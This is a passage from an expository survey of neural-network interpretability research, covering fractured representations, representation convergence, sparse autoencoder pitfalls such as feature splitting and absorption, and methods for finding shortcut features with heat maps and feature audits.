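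Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a layer, to check whether the trained network is well organised along directions that mix several units. The resulting pictures were only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on treating single units as special. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape.

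Human selection is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Picbreeder's users kept pictures whose offspring looked interesting, which favours networks that change gracefully when their weights change. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and later generations inherited the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues reply that they are not recommending Picbreeder as a training method and that its networks only have to show that a better organisation exists. The networks do show this, but the comparison cannot show that gradient descent causes fracture, because the two procedures also differ in wiring, selection and the order in which features appeared. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley in which the same kind of evolution, aimed at a fixed target image without human selectors, produced more bloated networks. They take this as a hint that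 the fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

For large models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues read such failures as signs that the models use separate mechanisms for the same task. This reading calls for caution, because their own experiment shows how little can be inferred about mechanisms from outputs. A model with one addition mechanism could also get the sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese if an earlier step passed that mechanism the wrong numbers.

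*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) defines a measure of entanglement in language models. The measure is how much performance changes on other facts and tasks after removing the weights that encode a fact for one task, such as answering a multiple-choice question. Damage to unrelated facts suggests entanglement, but we would expect damage to the same fact in another task if the model stored the fact only once.

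### Tests of the hypothesis

Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original paper, tested whether organisation affects forgetting. They trained each network on one region of its image to make a gradual change, such as opening the skull's mouth, then trained it back to the original, and repeated this for 30 cycles. They measured forgetting as the error that built up in the rest of the image. On four such changes, the evolved networks forgot less than the best gradient-trained networks the researchers could find. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, every network forgot a great deal.

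The changes came from varying the evolved networks' own weights, which gives those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model produce a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved skull network still forgot less on these, although not every generated change worked equally well. Adding spare units to the evolved networks increased forgetting, and adding more increased it further. They attribute this to a loss of unity, but spare units also give training more ways to disturb the picture.

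This test measures entanglement better than it measures fracture. Network B stores the slope twice, yet it would pass perfectly, because training on positive x never changes q and so cannot make the left arm worse. A test for fracture would have to check whether a change learned on one side also appears on the other.

Gradient descent can produce more regular hidden units if the training objective rewards regularity. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Stanley, added a second network trained to compress each hidden unit's picture into two numbers and rebuild it. They included the rebuilding error in the main network's loss, so training favoured simple patterns. On the butterfly, this gave more symmetric hidden units, though the results varied with the random starting weights. The method also produced many redundant units, so a representation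 can be regular without being unified.

Sheppard and colleagues then tried versions of the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97. With ordinary training, the transformer soon fitted its training examples but took a median of 98,000 steps to solve the held-out problems. The fastest version of the method took 8,000. In some versions, a compressing network with fixed random weights also gave a speed-up, though a smaller one, so part of the benefit may come from restricting the transformer's activity in almost any way.

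*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides a test from a separate group, using a score instead of judgement by eye. The researchers change each non-zero weight in turn and ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the model answers yes. Gradient-trained networks pruned with standard methods scored 0. When the researchers instead removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, networks with the same number of weights scored above 0 and had more symmetric hidden units. For each image, the score peaked at an intermediate depth.

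These results support the claim that ordinary training rarely finds the orderly solution, but also show that wiring and depth affect the outcome. One weakness of the score is that a weight that does almost nothing passes the test as easily as one that opens the mouth. Do and colleagues also trained one network to draw three images, and its units became harder to interpret. This counts against the hope that more data will unify a representation, though three images are far too few to settle this.

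### Whether large networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that networks' representations are becoming more alike as models grow, even between image and text models, and are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. As evidence, they report that larger vision and language models measure distances between items in increasingly similar ways. To compare two models this way, researchers could give an image model 1,000 photographs and a language model the matching captions, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in its own model. If four of a photograph's neighbours match those of its caption, the overlap for that pair is 40%.

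Some of this similarity may come from the method of measurement. If one model has 24 layers and the other 32, there are 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the best match will score high partly by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend with model size then largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity but remained for measures of shared neighbours. Larger models were more similar in which items they placed close together, but not in how close those items were.

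Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the negative half of that result. They show that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so whether models converge at that level remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical and suggests that part of the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

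Even full convergence would not refute Kumar and colleagues, because networks trained in similar ways could all converge on a fractured organisation. Networks can also have similar distances between inputs but use different mechanisms. Suppose one network counts apples and bricks with a single mechanism, a second has a separate mechanism for each, and both represent the total in the same form at layer 20. The distances between inputs at that layer are then identical in the two networks. Further training on apples alone could reveal the difference, since better counting would carry over to bricks only in the first network.

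## Whether the features that researchers extract are the network's own

Lindsey and colleagues' Texas features and Fel and colleagues' dictionary of 10,000 directions each came from an additional learning procedure, which the researchers used to break a network's activity into parts before interpreting them. Another procedure, or the same one with different settings, might have divided the activity differently. The parts may therefore reflect the method as well as the network.

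### Why single units often have no single meaning

Researchers look for directions because many units are polysemantic, like the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another in a layer with m units, so any further features have to overlap with others. The overlaps do little harm if only a few features are present at a time.

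Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features: dog as (1, 0), car as (−0.5, 0.87) and rain as (−0.5, −0.87). A picture of a dog produces the activity (1, 0). To read off "car", a later unit multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in the car direction and adds the results, which gives −0.5. It then applies max(0, z), which turns −0.5 into 0. The layer can therefore represent any one feature at a time without error. If a dog and a car appear together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the readout for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The first unit's activity depends on all three features, so it can't be accurately labelled with just one of them.

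*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) points out that polysemanticity is a property of a unit, while superposition is a property of a layer. Units can be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer of two units represents dog as (1, 1) and car as (1, −1), the two features do not interfere, but each unit responds to both. Polysemantic units are therefore weak evidence that a layer has more features than units. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured, entangled organisation causes polysemantic units.

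### How a sparse autoencoder extracts directions

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply sparse autoencoders to language models. A basic sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder:

z = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here x is the activity of a layer, and z lists the strength of each dictionary entry. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one entry, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions that should come close to x. The b's are fixed offsets. Training on activity recorded from a large body of text adjusts W_e, W_d and the offsets to minimise

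loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ zⱼ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Neither term measures meaning or how later layers use the activity.

The penalty makes training understate the strengths even when the directions are exactly right. Suppose a layer represents "blue" and "square" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, a picture of a blue square has a strength of 1 in each, and λ is 0.2. If the dictionary has an entry for each and sets both strengths to 1, the error is 0 and the penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. Lowering both strengths to 0.9 produces an error of 0.02 but cuts the penalty to 0.36, for a total loss of 0.38. A single "blue square" entry, pointing halfway between the two directions, lowers the loss further, to 0.28, because it needs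 a strength of only 1.41 to rebuild the activity exactly.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, the network needs only six features, but training pushes a large dictionary to learn all nine combinations. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest entries for each input. Training then no longer favours understating strengths, but one combined entry can still replace two separate ones.

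### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network's computation consists of interpretable features acting on one another, so a large enough dictionary of features would describe all of it. If this were true, researchers could check a model for dangerous features by going through the dictionary. Experiments such as the Texas swap provide good support for a weaker claim, that some concepts have their own directions. The strong hypothesis also requires every feature to be a direction, every direction to have one meaning, and the features together to account for the whole computation.

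Some features need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which the activity of a group of GPT-2's dictionary entries traces a circle for the days of the week. Describing a position on a circle takes two numbers. A dictionary could have seven separate entries for the days, but the list would not show that Monday follows Sunday. Defenders of the hypothesis could keep it by counting the whole circle as one feature, but the more broadly they define "feature", the harder the hypothesis is to test.

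It is also unclear what counts as one meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and the word doesn't determine which a network should represent. Other features may have a clear role but no everyday meaning. For example, someone who adds 47 and 38 by the school method carries a 1 from the units to the tens. That 1 appears in neither the question nor the answer, and only someone who knows the method can explain its purpose. A researcher who tried to name a feature like this from the inputs that activate it would probably fail.

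Finally, a network can follow a rule that none of its features represents. The network k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)] gives the same output for x and −x, but neither of its units represents this symmetry, which comes from how the weights are arranged. A language model might follow a rule of grammar, or pursue a goal, in the same way. Even when a feature exists, finding it leaves much unexplained. An entry that is active on legal text might respond to the word "plaintiff" or to the structure of an argument, and its label does not show how the network computes it.

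Dictionaries can still be useful despite these objections. A researcher can find one example of a worrying feature without a complete list, but would need one to certify that a model has no such feature.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries converge on canonical units, their term for a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

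To compare two dictionaries, they added entries from the larger one to the smaller one. An entry carried new information if adding it reduced the error in rebuilding the activity, and duplicated something already there if the error rose. Entries whose directions had no close match in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. By this standard, one dictionary was incomplete because 657 of the 1,536 entries in a dictionary twice its size were new, including one for the phrase "make sure".

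Many of the other entries were finer versions of entries in the smaller dictionary, a pattern known as feature splitting. In one earlier case, an entry for base64 text (computer data written as characters) split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text. Other entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in the smaller ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

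Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary from only 2,304 entries. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check such descriptions, they gave a language model the labels of the entries in a sum and asked which of five directions they made up. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

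The results count against the hope that simply enlarging a dictionary will reveal one correct list of features. They don't settle whether Einstein is a unit for GPT-2. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. Later layers might also use the Einstein direction as a whole, for instance to produce his birthplace, even though it can be written as a sum. Leask and colleagues studied two small models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

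### General features with gaps

Splitting is fairly harmless if each entry still detects what its label describes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that entries often do not. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one entry seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on the word "short", and an entry for "short" activated instead.

The "short" entry contained the missing information. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only a fifth as much as the main entry's did, but the "short" entry was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount. Suppressing this entry had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, suppressing the entry no longer had a significant effect.

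Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and attribute it to the pressure for sparsity. The word "short" always starts with S, so, as with the blue square, using one entry for both facts is sparser than using two. In a toy model with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only with another, the entry for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present.

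They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general entry is completely inactive and a single other entry activates in its place. These missed activations matter most when someone uses an entry to detect a behaviour. If an entry for deceptive behaviour is inactive, the model may still represent deception through a more specific entry.

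### Hierarchies that come from the dictionary

Splitting and absorption both affect what a researcher can infer from an apparent hierarchy of features. Suppose someone trains a small and a large dictionary on the layer with coloured shapes. The small one has an entry for "blue", and the large one has entries for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". The network represents colour and shape independently, so the apparent tree, with "blue" at its root and the other three entries as branches, comes from the sizes of the dictionaries.

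Absorption can hide the relation between a general feature and a specific one. The entry for "starts with S" does not activate on "short", so a researcher who checks which entries are active together would take the entries for "starts with S" and "short" to be alternatives. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption could also help researchers recover such relations, because it leaves a mismatch between the inputs that activate an entry and the direction the entry adds.

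A feature hierarchy requires later layers to build on earlier ones, so even a real order from general to specific within one layer does not establish one. Comparing dictionaries from different layers can also mislead, because if the dictionary for layer 20 is larger or sparser than the one for layer 10, its entries may be more specific for that reason alone. To show composition, researchers have to change an earlier feature and observe a later one, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Dallas and Texas.

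Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent absorption. They train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next, and each has to rebuild the activity by itself. If the smallest dictionary has no entry for "short", its "starts with S" entry has to be active on that word. This should reduce absorption, but it also imposes an order from general to specific, so finding that order in a nested dictionary is not evidence that the network has it.

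Nesting does not ensure that the entries are correct either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. An average of 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. All four kinds accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity, but the nested kind and two others recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which kept exactly the 20 strongest entries, recovered 43%. The features occurred independently, so the nested autoencoder had no hierarchy to preserve, but the result still shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activity fairly well when most of its entries are wrong.

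### Labels and pictures

Researchers usually label a dictionary entry or a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most and naming what they have in common. The label shows only that someone found a common theme in those examples. The entry or unit may respond to other things when it is less active, and it may not respond to some inputs that fit the label.

Pictures made by optimisation are open to a further problem. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can alter a network so that the visualization of a unit has nothing to do with the unit's role on ordinary images. One way to build such a unit is

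output = max(0, dog − k·s) + max(0, stripes − k·(1 − s))

Here "dog" and "stripes" are the outputs of two detectors, k is a large number, and s is 1 for the unnatural images that optimisation produces and 0 for photographs. The unit detects dogs in photographs, but a researcher who adjusts an image to maximise the unit's activity will see stripes.

Geirhos and colleagues show that a picture alone cannot rule out such units. They designed their networks to mislead, though, so their work does not show that ordinary training produces these units.

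### Predictions

Researchers can test an entry's label by using it to predict where the entry will be active. Heap and colleagues had a language model write labels for entries from Pythia models, then gave it texts with certain words marked and asked whether those words had activated the entry. They repeated this with models of the same design whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

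In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

A likely explanation is that each word in the text is rare, and a network with random weights still produces a recognisable pattern for each one. A dictionary can pick out that pattern, so a label such as "active on the word *river*" is correct and easy to confirm. Heap and colleagues found that dictionary entries from random networks stayed tied to one or a few words in every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. The trained networks had therefore learned something more abstract, but the labelling score did not reflect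 this.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They tested versions with random, fixed directions, versions with random, fixed patterns for activating the entries, and versions whose directions could move only slightly during training. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted versions scored 0.87 for labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used single entries to detect known concepts, the restricted versions scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

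In the version with slightly movable directions, training could turn each direction until its overlap with its random starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned part of size 0.6. That is large for a layer of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.02. The comparison therefore shows that good scores are compatible with largely arbitrary directions, but not that learning is unnecessary.

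A successful prediction shows that a label describes when an entry is active, but not that training created the pattern or that the network uses it. Tests of prediction also need to include inputs where the entry should be active but is not. Chanin and colleagues could find such gaps only because linear probes gave them an independent measure of which letter a word started with. No dictionary entry identified the first letter as accurately as the probes did.

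### Interventions

If changing a feature alters the output as expected from its label, the feature affects behaviour and the label describes at least part of its role. There is now considerable evidence of this kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports many such experiments on Claude models.

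The researchers did not use a sparse autoencoder to find their directions. They calculated how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the stream at the last layer, and averaged this over positions and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the token where the change occurs and t′ is that token or a later one. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final step, which turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, gives one direction per token. Moving the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" now or later.

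Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the stream's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, changing nothing else, the answer became 6. On 50 questions that needed one unstated fact, similar swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate fact worked only in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the "spider" direction did not simply encode the answer 8.

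As Opus 4.5 processed the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became the most active in that order, and interventions confirmed the order. The direction for 21 became the most active about 71% of the way through the layers, and the direction for 42 did so about 8 percentage points later. Both intermediate steps therefore occurred well past the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues had found little sign of such chains of steps in the second half of the models they studied, though those were different models.

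An intervention along a direction can succeed even if that direction is not one of the network's own units, because it may overlap with the direction that produces the effect. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.6, pushing the activity by 10 along the first moves it by 6 along the second. This may be why Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders did as well at targeted edits as trained ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. To show that a particular direction matters, researchers have to compare it with alternatives.

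Gurnee and colleagues made such a comparison. They built a separate representation of each unstated fact by averaging the activity over prompts that implied it, then split this into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant word directions fixed. Swaps were less reliable when the researchers reused one pair of directions across questions, such as replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. These swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and worked much better for countries than for number words.

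The labels are readable partly because the method looks only for directions linked to single tokens, so it misses concepts without a one-token name. The word directions active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers suppressed these directions, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

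In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model therefore used information about the language in a form that the swap did not change. That form may also have a readable description, but the word directions do not provide it.

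## Finding shortcut features by looking inside a model

When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude, they already knew which feature they wanted to change. An engineer who checks a trained model for shortcuts often doesn't know in advance which features to suspect, and has to find the ones that the model uses but shouldn't.

Confirming a suspected shortcut is much easier than discovering an unknown one. If a researcher suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the film, she can cover the tag and see whether the classifier's answers change, without looking inside the model. To discover the shortcut in the first place, she needs something to draw her attention to the tag.

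### Heat maps and the horse photographs

An attribution map, or heat map, gives each pixel a score for its part in a decision and displays the scores as colours. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation instead, which divides up the score itself. It starts at the output and works backwards, sharing out each unit's relevance among the units that fed it:

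Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those two units get relevances of 6 and 2 from it. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score.

Gradient maps and relevance maps can disagree. Suppose the score is 2x₁ + 5x₂, and an image has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. The gradient is larger for x₂ (5 versus 2), but all 6 points of the score came from x₁, so x₁ gets all the relevance.

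Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

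Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to sort them. They compute a map for every image of a class, shrink the maps to the same small size, and group similar ones by spectral clustering. Large gaps between the eigenvalues from the clustering indicate well-separated groups. A person then looks at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, the groups corresponded to a horse and rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide photograph, and hurdles and other riding scenery.

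The aeroplanes are a better example of discovering a shortcut than the tag, which individual maps had already revealed. The researchers had looked through the deep network's maps for all 20 classes and missed the aeroplane shortcut, which the clustering then revealed. For some aeroplanes, the network relied on the padding, the strips added to make a photograph square. The padding was mostly plain blue for this class, and changing it strongly affected the output.

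This method suits tags and borders because the clustering compares maps by location, and these cues occupy the same place in many images. It would probably have more trouble with a cue whose position varies between images or that covers the whole image.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

To measure how often heat maps miss a shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know, because successful discoveries don't include the misses. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. On backgrounds without animals, the network classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut.

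Most of the maps the researchers tested highlighted the background. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly (1, 2 and 1), mainly because its answers were visibly wrong. People can't spot a shortcut this way while it still produces correct answers.

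In that experiment, every image contained the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the person checking the model does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of its answers switched to the linked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the shortcuts.

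They compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using an index on which 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 counts as very similar. On hand X-rays with a tag, four kinds of map scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that used the tag, but still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a model that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 with the shortcut and 0.73 to 0.81 without it, so the maps barely distinguished the two models. One reason may be that a map partly reflects the image itself. In the 2020 study, some kinds of map stayed much the same after the researchers reset the weights of the network's later layers.

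#### Why people miss unknown shortcuts

A map can highlight a tag only if the image has one. If 2% of the images have a tag and an engineer inspects 20 at random, there is a 67% chance that none of them has a tag. She also has to map the evidence for the right class, because the tag may not affect the others.

On hand X-rays without a tag, the two models' maps differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But this difference does not show that the shortcut is a tag, and an engineer with a single model has no normal model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, but its evidence also comes from comparing models with and without the shortcut.

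The blurred background was harder still to detect, and no kind of map revealed it reliably, even when the researchers knew about it. A map that highlighted the background correctly would show where the evidence is, but not whether the model responds to the blur, the colour or the objects there.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept's direction in a layer. To find that direction, a person collects examples of the concept, such as images with a tag, and trains a linear probe. Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. However, someone has to think of the concept first. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the model with the shortcut looked normal.

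They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. The influence method lists the training images that most affected a prediction.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
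|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the shortcut model. Heat maps lowered its median rating by a point compared with no explanation, but the resulting 3 is closer to indecision than to rejection. These medians measure willingness to recommend a model, not how many people identified the shortcut.

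The researchers also checked their models by adding a tag and counting how many answers changed, which gave a much clearer result than any of the explanations. The tag changed more than 85% of answers for one group of models and less than 10% for the other, though part of this gap exists because they left out models in between. Still, an engineer who already suspects a tag has little reason to prefer a heat map to this test. Heat maps are more useful for suggesting what to test.

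### Feature-by-feature audits of ImageNet classifiers

Researchers can go through a model's features and judge whether the model should be using each one, rather than explaining one decision at a time. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this for 232 ImageNet classes in *Salient ImageNet*. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because the units of such networks tend to be easier to recognise. For each class, they picked the five units in the penultimate layer that contributed most to the class score on average, giving 1,160 unit-class pairs.

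Five online workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the unit most, heat maps for the unit, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. They then decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers made 5,800 judgements in total. By majority vote, they placed 160 of the features outside the main object, and these features affected 93 of the classes.

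To test whether other networks used the same cues, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the features highlighted. Four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise outside the object as from noise on it. For drakes (male ducks), noise on any of the cues outside the bird reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the bird's own features reduced it by less than 5%.

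A cue that helps a network recognise a duck is not always harmful, since people use context too. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for features strong enough to make a network predict a class when the object is absent. They also searched an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but used directions instead of single units. For each class, they multiplied every unit's activity by its weight in the class score and found the main directions in which these products varied across the training images. One direction for hummingbirds picked out photographs with a bird feeder, which was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

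For each of the 128 strongest directions in a class, a program altered a plain grey image to activate that direction. The researchers kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. One researcher inspected these images, along with training photographs and heat maps, and marked a direction if it consistently showed something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained.

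Neuhaus and colleagues then searched nine million other photographs for ones that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks, three of them trained in the ordinary way, classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some feeder pictures showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class, but the networks still classified these pictures as hummingbirds.

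They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. For each class, they measured how often a network gave a real example a higher class score than a photograph with only the cue. The average was 0.80 for ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, and 0.91 for a version first trained on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Guessing would give 0.5, and a network without the shortcuts would get close to 1. However, they included a photograph only if at least two of four networks misclassified it. The dataset therefore shows that these errors occur on real images, but not how often a cue such as a bird feeder causes one.

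Neither audit gives a complete count. Neuhaus and colleagues note that an earlier search using single units listed 630 features in 357 classes, partly, they say, because its criteria were looser. That search still missed the bird feeder, because the most influential units for hummingbirds mostly responded to similar photographs. Using adversarially trained networks also limits the count, because a search through their features is unlikely to find the non-robust features that ordinary networks use.

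### Language models and sparse autoencoders as sources of suspects

Recent methods use language models for more of the search. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read 5,000 training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another. They then had a language model rewrite texts to remove each of these patterns while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier became less confident in the associated label.

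On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this process produced ten patterns, including shared words and negation. Removing them affected BERT in nine of the ten cases and RoBERTa, a similar model trained more extensively, in six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was strongly associated with contradiction, so a search through the data alone would have listed it as a shortcut, but neither model relied on it.

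Ravuru and Srivastava compared their method with simple word counts on a dataset of toxic comments. The ten words that the counts linked most strongly to toxicity were all insults. The language model's patterns also included references to six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators had labelled, although the model was never given those labels. A classifier that treats the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity has learned a shortcut, which word counts would have missed in this dataset.

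The method generates candidate shortcuts automatically and tests the classifier on altered data, without looking inside the classifier. It can find only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes tone and topic. The edits may also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect is an upper limit on that pattern's effect.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. An agent proposes a property that a vision model may depend on, tests the proposal, and revises it if the model doesn't behave as predicted. The paper also introduces 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependencies, so researchers can check such agents against known answers.

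*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur in the moments that most influence a classifier. The researchers planted five shortcuts, and the classifiers learned four of them. The method clearly named three of those four and produced no false alarms. It described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound.

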